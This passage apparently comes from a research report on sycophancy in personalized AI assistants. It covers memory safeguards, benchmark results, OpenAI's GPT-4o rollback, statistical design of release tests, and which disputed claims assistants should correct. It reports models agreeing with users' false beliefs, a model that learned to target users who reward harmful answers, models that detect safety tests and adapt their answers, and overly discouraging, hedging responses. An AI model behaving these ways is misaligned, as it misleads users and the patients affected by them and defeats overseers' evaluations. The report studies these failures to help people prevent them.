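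Ning and colleagues compared Self-ReCheck with other safeguards, including their own MemAdapter. The table shows their results on PersistBench, a test of failures caused by long-term memory, averaged over five memory systems. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the failure rates cover three attempts at each case.

| Safeguard | Brings in memories from an unrelated area | Sycophantic because of a memory | Fails to use a helpful memory |
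|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| Self-ReCheck | 24.8% | 77.1% | 5.2% |
| Caution disclaimer | 34.7% | 72.0% | 3.4% |
| MemAdapter | 29.7% | 54.1% | 3.6% |

Self-ReCheck was the best of these at keeping out unrelated memories but hardly reduced sycophancy, probably because the memory that leads a model to agree with the user is often relevant to the question. When the cardiologist asks about a heart drug, for example, any relevance filter would let her profession through.

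In the experiment that motivates MemAdapter, Ning and colleagues assembled 75 cases in which the stored memory was accurate, harmless and relevant, but not enough to settle the question. Adding the memory lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the 72 answers that had been right, 14 became wrong, and all 14 followed the memory. The experiment shows that accurate memories can mislead a model, but not how often they do in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the cases by hand and rewrote some of them.

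MemAdapter keeps all the retrieved memories and limits what each one may affect. The model first lists different tasks in which a memory might come up, and what the memory could and could not justify in each. For the cardiologist's profession, one rule might be that the memory can set the level of detail but can't count as evidence about a particular patient. The model then turns these rules into instructions for the current question. Finally, it writes the answer and a private record of the source for each main part, and checks that the sources support those parts and that it used each memory only as instructed. The first stage doesn't depend on the question, so a developer could presumably run it once, when the assistant saves the memory.

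*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that covers both when to ignore a memory and when to use it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MemAdapter raised average accuracy on it from 58.4% to 88.3% across the five memory systems. With the simplest memory system, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 89.9%. Much of that gain came from making the model review its memories again, since three generic rounds of reflection reached 84.2% with the same system.

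Two details make the result less impressive. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, MemAdapter added only about 3 points on two of the memory systems and lowered their scores for personalizing with valid memories by 5 and 9 points. The largest gain is hard to explain. On questions where a memory conflicts with the evidence, accuracy with the memory system LightMem rose from 4% to 97%. Yet Xiang and colleagues found that LightMem usually failed to retrieve the evidence for these questions, and MemAdapter doesn't change which memories are retrieved. Perhaps the model answered from general knowledge because a preference couldn't settle the question.

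*OP-Bench* tested five other ways of filtering or condensing memories and found a similar trade-off. The methods that improved its scores most (by up to 20.0%) often made models worse at recalling and using what they knew about the user (by up to 8.5%). With all of them, models still scored well below what they scored without any memory.

### What the notes leave out

Some of the damage happens earlier, when the assistant writes its notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception and an assistant replied. They then asked GPT-5.2 a related question in a new conversation and counted how often it dropped a correct answer for the user's mistaken one. With the whole earlier conversation in the prompt, this happened on 1.5% of science and medical questions and 6.1% of moral ones. With notes from Mem0, a commercial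 memory system, the rates were 4.3% and 41.0%.

Mem0's notes mostly recorded what the user had said and left out the assistant's objections. The cardiologist's file might include her view that A is the better treatment but not that the assistant had cited trials favouring B. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with short summaries of both sides of the conversation, the rates fell to 1.3% and 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate recall test rose from 73.6% to 75.7%, so the improvement didn't come from forgetting the user.

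This is one of the least demanding safeguards, and unlike most of the others, it had no visible drawback in this test. However, the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, and Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as histories grow. The moral questions also had only two possible answers and a strong consensus about which was right. The science questions are closer to factual correction, but memory's effect on them was only a few points even without the safeguard.

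Discarding users' beliefs altogether would be a mistake, because correct beliefs can help the model fix its errors. When the simulated user was right, Mem0's notes led the model to correct 37.8% of the science answers it otherwise got wrong.

### Telling the model to be careful

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the prompt. Xiang and colleagues reminded DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. They tested four ways of giving the model its memories, and the reminder raised average accuracy by 5.2 points in one and lowered it by up to 5.5 points in the other three. It helped most where memory conflicted with evidence, raising accuracy by up to 31.6 points, but it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on questions where the model should have personalized its answer.

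Asking the model "Are you sure?" was much worse, lowering average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points. Xiang and colleagues think the question reinforces answers that the memory has already shaped. Another possibility is that the model treats it as pressure from the user and abandons correct answers.

Ning and colleagues got a very different result from a caution disclaimer on the same benchmark and model. The disclaimer raised average accuracy by 16 to 20 points and also improved personalization. It comes from Bensal and colleagues, and it warns that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions and tells the model to judge the question as a neutral observer. That is more specific than a reminder to use memory appropriately, which could explain part of the difference. But it is odd that an instruction to be neutral would improve personalization, so other differences in the prompts or grading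 probably matter too.

In Bensal and colleagues' own tests, the disclaimer reduced sycophancy to 2.4% on science questions and 26.5% on moral questions, a smaller reduction than summaries produced. It also lowered recall by one point. A caution instruction is easy to try, but a developer would have to test the exact wording with their own memory system, including on questions where the memory should be used.

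### Are facts and preferences separable inside a model?

If a model represented facts and preferences separately, a developer could remove a profile's influence on one without affecting the other. Sun and colleagues argue that the two are entangled. They say the shift $v_u$ is not at right angles to the directions in which the model represents facts, so adding a user's history also changes how the model represents facts.

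Their evidence for this is indirect. They compared the model's final-layer activity for answers written with and without the history, and found the two were less similar when the personalized answer was wrong. But a wrong answer uses different words from a right one, so its activity would differ even if facts and preferences were perfectly separate.

Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, and could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the others. They studied models without personalization, but if the same holds for a model with a user profile, a developer could reduce agreement with the cardiologist's false claims without making the assistant colder or more likely to reject her true ones.

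The two findings are compatible. The shift $v_u$ is the total effect of a history, including vocabulary, tone and any pull towards the user's beliefs. It can overlap with the model's representation of facts even if each of its parts has a direction of its own. In that case the remedy would be to remove only the harmful part. If $d$ is a direction of length one for sycophantic agreement, the corrected activity would be

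$$\tilde h = h(x,u) - (v_u \cdot d)\,d$$

Neither paper tests this. Removing $d$ would leave style unchanged only if $d$ were at right angles to the directions for style, and two directions can be distinct without being at right angles. If the angle between $d$ and a direction for warmth were 60 degrees, removing $d$ would weaken the warmth by a quarter.

Evidence from behaviour is also divided. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth raised their error rates, which suggests a link between tone and factual accuracy. In Kelley and Riedl's advice experiments, profiles made models both gentler and more likely to challenge the user's framing, so the link is not fixed.

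It is also unclear whether a probe can detect distortion. Bensal and colleagues trained small text classifiers to predict when a memory would change a correct answer to a wrong one, and most did only modestly better than chance. The probe by Sun and colleagues was much more accurate, perhaps because it uses the model's internal activity or because its task, telling factual questions from personal ones, is easier. A better test would be to train the probe only on factual questions, some where the user's history changed the answer and some where it didn't.

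### Personalization stored in weights

None of these experiments used per-user preference optimization, but some of the methods should carry over to it. Answering first, then personalizing, is the easiest to adapt. If a user's preferences are stored in an adapter, the system can switch the adapter off to decide what to recommend and on again to write the reply. With the adapter on, the model is trained to please the user and might remove the correction, so something other than that model should check that the reply still contains the recommendation.

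The same order works when a personalized reward model chooses among several drafts. In the earlier example, the base policy agreed with the cardiologist's false claim 20% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts raised that to 97%. Suppose the system instead finds the recommendation that most of the drafts make, then uses her reward model to choose among only those drafts. If the drafts are independent, the system would agree with her false claim less than 1% of the time, and she would still get the wording she likes best. But on questions where the base policy is usually wrong, taking the majority would make errors more frequent.

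Hard steering needs an unpersonalized model to compare with, because $v_u$ is defined as a difference from one. With an adapter, the developer can run the model once with the adapter and once without. If the developer had retrained all the weights for one user, they would have to keep a copy of the original model. The probe might also need retraining for each user, because every adapter changes the model's activity differently.

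Memory filters and summaries don't transfer directly to adapters, which contain no separate memories to drop or rewrite. The nearest equivalent is to exclude from training any of the user's comparisons in which the two answers differ in their facts. Caution instructions can go into any prompt, but an adapter trained on choices that reward agreement may still make the model agree.

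## Can a held-out test decide whether a personalized model is released?

None of the safeguards described so far is guaranteed to work, so a developer still has to check whether the finished assistant corrects people. One way is a pushback evaluation, which tests whether a model corrects false claims and keeps its correct answers when users dispute them. The developer can require a model to pass this test before release. OpenAI had no such requirement in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that had passed the company's tests. The update proved so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

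### The GPT-4o rollback

In a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. It gave much more detail later that week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added the reward from users' ratings described earlier and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did. Neither the added reward nor the memory change involved optimizing the model for each user's preferences.

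Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like the new model. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. No release test measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

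The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it.

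A release test has to measure something that the personalization isn't optimizing. The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to improve. If users reward agreement with their mistakes, a more sycophantic model will do better on such a test. The same would happen if a developer asked the cardiologist how satisfied she was with an assistant trained on her ratings.

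OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people had a sycophantic assistant for several days despite the quick response.

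OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised more personalization, including a choice of default personalities and real-time feedback that lets users shape the assistant. Personalization makes release testing harder, because a developer learns little about the versions users create by testing the default model.

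### What companies test now

OpenAI started measuring sycophancy and reported scores when it released GPT-5. It is unclear how much such scores count in its current release decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. These cover deception and mental-health conversations with adversarial simulated users, but none mentions sycophancy or memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update, adds a test called MentalHealthBench. A sycophancy test could still come under one of the broader headings.

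OpenAI has formal thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) identifies which evaluations help decide whether a model has reached a level such as "High" or "Critical" in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and which are only informational. The company doesn't appear to have published a comparable threshold for sycophancy.

Anthropic comes closer to measuring both kinds of error. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 and slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Measuring these responses would reveal a model that had become less sycophantic by becoming harsh, but could miss overcorrection in a model that rejects valid corrections in a friendly tone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results compared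 with Mythos 5 on a set of safety evaluations that includes user wellbeing. Anthropic still released the models, so it seems to weigh such results together instead of applying a fixed limit to each.

The most relevant public results for Google seem to come from outside researchers. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with stored memories on 200 deliberately difficult cases and got at least one sycophantic answer in each. None of the three companies appears to have published a sycophancy test that a model must pass before release and that runs with user profiles or memory switched on.

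### Demands from US states

On 9 December 2025, a group of US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and ten other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. The group had 42 members, according to Pennsylvania's attorney general (*AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025). The attorneys general asked the companies to test models for harmful sycophancy before offering them to the public, publish the results before each rollout, allow independent audits, and recall a product if they couldn't stop its dangerous outputs. They also asked the companies to keep revenue out of safety decisions and continue monitoring after release. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to these measures.

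The letter draws on OpenAI's longer account, including its explanation of how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce sycophancy. But the letter sets no pass mark and doesn't mention memory or user profiles, so a company could comply by testing a model without any information about the user.

Lawsuits followed the letter, though not necessarily because of it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. At least four of the eight had signed the letter. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, as Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also allege insufficient safety testing and cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep adding them,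 according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

### What a usable gate would measure

A test that decides whether a personalized assistant is released should pair each false claim, such as the cardiologist's view that treatment A is better for a certain patient, with a true claim of the same kind, to catch overcorrection. Each test message that makes or implies a claim should be run once with personalization and once without. Comparing the two results separates the effect of the profile, memory or adapter from weaknesses that the shared model already had.

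The simulated user should also push back more than once. If a model gives in to any one objection 8% of the time, and each objection is an independent chance, it will give in to at least one of four objections 28% of the time. The objections should add pressure but no evidence. In some conversations, though, the user should offer a good reason to change the answer, because otherwise a model that never yields would get a perfect score.

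For each persona $u$, let $a_u$ be the rate of inappropriate agreement with personalization and $a_u^0$ the rate without it, and let $o_u$ and $o_u^0$ be the rates of overcorrection. The gate could then require

$$\overline{a_u - a_u^0} \le d, \qquad \overline{o_u - o_u^0} \le d, \qquad \max_u a_u \le c, \qquad \max_u o_u \le c$$

where a bar means an average over personas. The limit $d$ restricts how much worse personalization may make either error on average. The limit $c$ protects the worst-served persona, whose results an average could hide. It also catches a shared model that already agrees with half of all false claims, which would satisfy the conditions on averages if personalization made it no worse. A developer might choose 3 points for $d$ and 30% for $c$, but how much harm is tolerable is a judgment, and medical questions would call for lower limits.

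Switching personalization off would satisfy the conditions on averages, so the release test also has to check that the assistant still personalizes. In one experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only memories that were similar enough to the question. As they raised the required similarity, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

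The developer must keep the probes out of training, and personalization creates unusual ways for them to leak in. An assistant with memory may save a probe as a note about the user, or a training program may mix the simulated user's reactions with the real user's feedback. So the test should run on a copy of the assistant that can't save anything, and the developer should replace the claims used in the probes from time to time.

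### Existing benchmarks

PersistBench has 200 sycophancy cases. Each case puts invented memories in the system prompt, including some that reveal a belief or attribute of the user, and then asks a neutral question. A judge model rates three answers to each question, and the case counts as a failure if any of them is bad. Across 18 models, all since superseded, the median failure rate was 97.8%. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of cases. Failures fell substantially when the researchers turned memory off. People checked every case for realism, and the judge ranked models much as human raters did.

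Rates this high are unsuitable for deciding whether to release a model. If the current model already fails 98% of cases, a new version has almost no room to do measurably worse. The rates also probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because a search program looked for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, although Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that the rates approximate the risk in deployment. The scoring raises them further, because a model fails a case if any of its three answers is sycophantic. A model that gives a sycophantic answer 30% of the time would fail 66% of cases if its three answers were independent.

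*OP-Bench* tests models with and without memory and scores their resistance to false claims, where 100 is complete resistance. On 100 factual items, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with it, depending on the memory system. These items make up 6% of the benchmark, and more than half of the rest test for repetitive answers, so a developer would have to check the factual score separately from the overall average.

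The table compares both benchmarks with the requirements above.

| Requirement | PersistBench | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| True claims as well as false ones | No, but it tests the use of helpful memories | No |
| With and without personalization | Yes, as a control | Yes |
| Several turns of pressure | Partly: 150 questions come at the end of longer conversations, without repeated objections | No |
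| A limit for the worst users | No, each case has its own set of memories | Hardly: 20 users with about five factual items each |
| Probes kept out of training | No, the cases are public | No, the items are public |

Both benchmarks can help a developer find problems before release, but the release decision needs private probes.

*Personalized RewardBench* is less suitable, because it can't reveal a loss of factual correction. This reward-model test deliberately pairs answers that are both of high general quality, so that they differ mainly in how well they follow the user's own criteria. Human raters gave the preferred answers 4.94 to 4.99 out of 5 for factuality, and the others 4.55 to 4.72.

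Suppose a reward model scores an answer as $r = s + w\,t$, where $s$ measures how well the answer suits the user, $t$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $w$ is the weight on correctness. If both answers are correct, the gap between their scores is

$$r_1 - r_2 = (s_1 + w) - (s_2 + w) = s_1 - s_2$$

The weight $w$ cancels out, so a reward model with $w = 2$ would get the same accuracy on the benchmark as one with $w = -2$, which rewards falsehoods. The design is sensible for measuring how well a model captures personal taste. To detect a loss of factual correction, a developer would have to add pairs in which the incorrect answer suits the user better, such as an elegant technical answer that recommends A paired with a plain one that recommends B.

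### How many probes?

Suppose the assistant agrees with 20% of false claims without personalization, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 27%. This is close to the average effect of a matching profile that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. If each condition uses its own probes, the number needed per condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.27 \times 0.73\,\big]}{(0.27 - 0.20)^2} \approx 570$$

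The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%. Detecting a rise half as large would take about 2,200 probes per condition.

Using the same probes in both conditions reduces the number needed, because differences between probes no longer add noise to the comparison. If personalization turns correction into agreement on 9% of probes and agreement into correction on 2%, detecting the 7-point net rise in agreement takes about 175 probes. These figures assume independent probes, and ten rewordings of one claim about treatment A provide less information than ten different claims.

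Small tests are risky if the rule is to release the model unless the test finds a significant rise. With 50 probes per condition in an unpaired test, the chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 27% is only about 13%, so the worse model would usually pass. The rule also gives the developer an incentive to keep the test small.

A better rule requires the upper end of a confidence interval for the rise to lie below the limit $d$, so a test that is too small blocks the release instead of permitting it. Suppose the limit is 3 points, personalization causes no real rise, and the paired answers differ on 10% of probes. With a one-sided 95% interval, the test would need about 690 probes to give the model an 80% chance of passing.

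### Many users, changing models

Testing every user this way is impractical. An unpaired test for each of a million users would take more than a billion answers, and the developer would have to repeat a user's test whenever that user's adapter changed. Among 1,000 users whose assistants were no worse than before, about 25 would also show a significant rise by chance. Correcting for 1,000 comparisons would increase the number of probes needed per condition from 570 to about 1,750.

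Testing the personalization procedure on a sample of personas is more practical. The developer simulates feedback from each persona, trains an adapter or builds up a memory in the usual way, and runs the held-out test on the result. Some personas should strongly prefer agreement. A pass is evidence that the procedure keeps factual correction intact, at least for users who resemble the personas.

Harm confined to a few users is hard to find by sampling. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated user feedback, and it learned to target the 2% of users who rewarded harmful answers. A random sample of 20 personas would have only a 33% chance of including at least one such user. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 personas.

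Even then, averages would probably miss failures that affect only a few users. If agreement rose from 20% to 70% for 2% of users and stayed the same for everyone else, the mean would rise by one point, which takes more than 25,000 probes per condition to detect. Testing each persona separately takes far fewer probes. With 150 personas, about 30 probes per condition for each would be enough to detect a 50-point rise, even after correcting for 150 comparisons. That comes to about 9,000 answers across both conditions, which an automatic grader could handle. Some personas will score badly by chance, so the developer should retest the worst ones on fresh probes before blocking a release.

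Per-user models keep changing after release as new ratings and memories arrive. A developer can run private probes on a rotating sample of live adapters and, when an adapter fails, go back to its previous version or the shared model. Nobody has to read users' conversations to do this, although the answers to the probes may reveal something about them.

Checking more often produces more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a monthly check would wrongly flag 46% of unchanged assistants at least once a year, so developers should first follow up a failed check with a larger one. Ordinary usage data can also help reveal problems. OpenAI recognized the GPT-4o problem within two days of completing the rollout by watching early usage and user feedback, even though favourable reactions in its A/B test had misled it.

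### Grader error and test awareness

Automatic graders make mistakes, and the one that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched human labels about 92% of the time. Suppose a grader misses 8% of agreeing answers and wrongly flags 8% of corrections. True agreement rates of 20% and 27% would then be measured as 24.8% and 30.7%. The measured rise would be 5.9 points instead of 7, and detecting it would take about 900 probes per condition instead of 570.

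Grader errors distort the result more if personalization makes the grader less accurate. Suppose a profile makes the assistant more tactful and, when it is used, the grader misses 30% of the answers that agree with the user. The measured rate with the profile would be 24.7%, and the 7-point rise would disappear. People should therefore check samples of answers from both conditions separately.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has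 found that its newer models can often recognize tests, and such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that awareness of being tested had affected a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But the blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure doesn't measure the size or direction of the effect.

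These results come from audits for misaligned behaviour. A question about a heart drug looks more like ordinary use, so models may suspect a test less often in a pushback evaluation. Still, even occasional recognition could distort a release test. If a model recognized a quarter of the probes as tests and corrected the user in all of those, a true agreement rate of 27% would be measured as about 20%.

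A model can probably recognize a neat invented profile followed by an obvious error as a test. Developers can make probes more realistic by continuing real conversations, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 for sycophancy, provided the users give permission. They can also compare the model's answers on probes where its reasoning mentions a test with its answers on the rest. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI supplements its static tests by monitoring models during training and internal use and by having AI agents search for misbehaviour. For a personalized assistant, the most useful addition would be a graded sample of real conversations. If false claims there go uncorrected much more often than expected from the probes, the developer should treat the model as having failed the release gate.

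## Which claims should be fixed when truth is disputed or correction is unwanted?

Truthfulness rewards, constraints, examples of disagreement and release tests all depend on someone labelling claims as true or false. Labelling is manageable for arithmetic and much of medicine, but people also bring an assistant open scientific disputes, moral judgments and reports of how they feel, and some would rather not be corrected at all. If developers label too many claims as false, the assistant will lecture people, but if they label too few, personalization can still change what it presents as fact.

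### Five kinds of claim

The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built has seven labels. Two are for valid or partly valid claims. The other five are for claims that the evidence refutes, empirical claims without adequate support, claims with substantial evidence or expert opinion on both sides, claims based on faith or values, and personal experiences that nobody else can check. For each of these five, the table suggests what an assistant should keep the same for every user.

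| Claim | Example | Same for every user | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Giving flecainide to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack saves lives | The conclusion that it doesn't | Wording, length, technical detail |
| Unsupported | A new heart drug also protects memory, which nobody has tested | The statement that evidence is lacking | How far to discuss the idea |
| Contested | Eating very little salt is bad for the heart | The account of the evidence and the stated confidence | Depth and order |
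| Value-based | It is wrong to switch off a dying patient's defibrillator | Any factual premises | The values the advice starts from |
| Personal | "These tablets make me feel foggy" | Only the refusal to deceive | Sympathy, questions, what to do next |

Many cardiologists once believed the claim about flecainide, because extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death and the drug suppresses them. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on flecainide or a similar drug died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. A cardiologist who trained before the trial should hear the same conclusion as everyone else, though she may want more detail about the trial.

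The assistant can truthfully tell every user that nobody has tested an unsupported claim, but it can easily go too far and call the claim false. It should also express the same confidence to everyone. Tolety, Mika and colleagues warn in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that a model may match its stated certainty to the user's. If the evidence warrants 20% confidence, telling an enthusiast "quite possibly" and a sceptic "almost certainly not" would mislead both, although a fact-checker might pass each answer on its own.

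Researchers disagree about the effects of eating very little salt. Some studies found more heart disease among people who do, while critics reply that these studies measured salt intake poorly and included people who ate little salt because they were already ill. An honest assistant gives both points and weighs them the same way whoever asks. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) uses a design that could test this. It keeps the policy question and the answer options fixed and changes only an opening line, for example from "As a progressive Democrat" to "As a conservative Republican". It concludes that political bias audits capture models' sycophancy toward whoever they infer is running the audit. Because the identity is in the prompt, this is close to prompt personalization, though without a stored profile.

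In the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, raters also preferred the more agreeable answer on contested claims. The margin for factual claims was 9.8 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 7.8 in Chatbot Arena, and for moral claims it was 14.7 and 19.6 points. Those choices came from many raters, and agreeing with a contested view isn't necessarily a mistake. But an assistant trained with a reward fitted to one person's choices could learn to tell her that a scientific dispute has been settled in her favour.

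When experts disagree about a claim, it would be better to reward an answer for reporting that most reject it and some accept it, which is true and which a grader can check, than to set the truth reward equal to the share of experts who support the answer. With the share-based reward, users' preferences can decide whether the assistant corrects the claim. Suppose a user believes a claim that four in five experts reject, and agreeing with the user adds 0.8 points. Correcting the claim gets 0.8 points, but endorsing it gets 1 point (0.2 for truth and 0.8 for agreement), so the assistant would endorse it to believers and reject it to sceptics. If the experts had unanimously rejected the claim, correction would have got 1 point and endorsement 0.8, so even believers would have been corrected.

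Value-based claims often rest on a factual premise. Someone may think it wrong to switch off a dying patient's defibrillator because she believes this stops the heart, when it only prevents the device from giving shocks. The assistant should correct this belief for every user who holds it, and can then help religious and secular users reason from their own values, even if they reach different decisions.

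Tolety and colleagues ask whether agreement is sycophantic when a question has no true answer, and leave this open. One reasonable test is whether the assistant presents the agreement as its own judgment. It can honestly show two users what follows from their respective values, but if they hold opposite views, it can't honestly tell both of them "you're right", because it can't sincerely believe both.

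If a user says she feels foggy, nobody can refute that, and the assistant has no reason to try. But whether the tablets are the cause is an empirical question, and the assistant should treat it as one. The SycoDrift test set separates even personal claims into "grounded" and "distorted" ones, so its grader doesn't have to accept everything people say about themselves.

One message can contain several kinds of claim. The grader by Bhattacharjee and colleagues evaluates each claim separately and gives the whole response the worst safety-critical result. This works for testing, but in training, a separate reward for each claim would show the model which sentence was wrong.

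### When users ask for less correction

"Be brief and drop the caveats" is mostly a request about style, and many caveats should be dropped. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic constantly add qualifications and small disagreements that have little to do with whether a claim is true. This is one user's impression, but if accurate, dropping such caveats would make answers more truthful as well as shorter. The assistant should keep a qualification if leaving it out could change what the user does. "B, unless her kidneys are failing" is brief enough for almost anyone, and if the evidence is weak, "probably B" is only one word longer than "B".

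An assistant told "Do not correct small mistakes" can comply by staying silent, which doesn't in itself assert anything false. If the cardiologist dates a trial to 2018 when it appeared in 2019, and the date doesn't matter, the assistant can let it pass or use the right year in its own sentence without comment. Silence misleads when she has asked the assistant to check her work, because she will take it as approval. It also misleads when the answer builds on the error, or when the error could hurt someone. A slip as small as writing 50 mg for 5 mg could kill a patient. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise rate omitting a relevant concern as more agreeable than a neutral response.

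An explicit setting would handle this request better than per-user preference optimization. A developer can write a setting that turns off corrections of trivial slips but never of dosing errors. A reward model would be trained only on her dislike of being corrected about dates, and it may generalize this to doses. Tolety and colleagues recommend controls that let users choose how closely the assistant aligns with them, or see contrasting views beside a personalized answer. Such controls would also make the choice visible to the user.

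"Agree with me" can mean several things. If the cardiologist wants the best case for treatment A because she has to defend it in a debate, the assistant can write it without claiming to believe it. If she wants support after a bad day, it can acknowledge that the decision is hard and agree with whatever she has right. But if she wants it to tell her sincerely that A is better for this patient, it can't do so without deceiving her. It can state its disagreement clearly once and then stop arguing, since repeating the same correction in every message would add no information. It should raise the correction again if she is about to act on the mistake in a new case.

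Her consent also has limits. An adult may reasonably choose not to hear about the risks of her own hobby, but the cardiologist can't refuse a correction on behalf of her patient, who would take the wrong drug and has no say in the assistant's settings.

### Whose decision is it?

Tolety and colleagues argue that maximizing personalization with current methods will "almost inevitably" produce sycophancy. When a question has an objective answer, they would personalize only the style of the response. They consider subjective questions the most dangerous because, with no correct answer to check against, an assistant could echo its user without anyone noticing. Their remedies include penalizing excessive agreement and rewarding dissent, but a general reward for dissent could produce the habit Horn describes.

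They also answer the objections that users will abandon sycophantic products for more useful ones and that people will notice flattery and adjust. They reply that social media became polarizing even though users were free to leave, that individuals often can't tell personalization from reinforced bias, and that employees may have to use whichever model their company buys. The comparison with social media is only an analogy. The GPT-4o episode supports both sides, since users at first liked the sycophantic update and their feedback then helped expose it. A single user's adapter would not attract that kind of public attention, so the market is a weaker safeguard against sycophancy in individually trained models.

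In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) accept that personalization has benefits and propose bounds at three levels. Governments would rule out some outputs for everyone, model providers would add their own restrictions, and users would adjust what remains. Recommending the wrong treatment in a private chat will rarely break a law on what models may output, so under this scheme each provider would probably choose whether to require truth invariance, and could later drop the requirement.

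The case for user autonomy starts from the power providers gain by deciding which claims are fixed. People choose their own newspapers, doctors and churches, and a company with hundreds of millions of users is a worrying arbiter of truth. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that more people should be able to understand and help shape AI, and that control over it should not be concentrated in the hands of a few. OpenAI's current Spec warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

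This argument is strong for values and contested questions, and it is a good reason to keep the list of refuted claims short. But it is a much weaker defence of per-user preference optimization. The cardiologist never asked her assistant to hide evidence against A. The assistant learned to do so from her ratings, and she has no way of knowing that it did. Respecting her autonomy would require at least that she ask for this herself.

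### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes explicit requests from inferences by giving each principle a level of authority. Context alone, including a user's history, can override a "guideline". Overriding a user-level default requires an explicit instruction, and no user can override a root-level rule. OpenAI promises that personalization in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, will never override anything above a guideline. It encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it, so many personalized assistants built on its models may not be covered.

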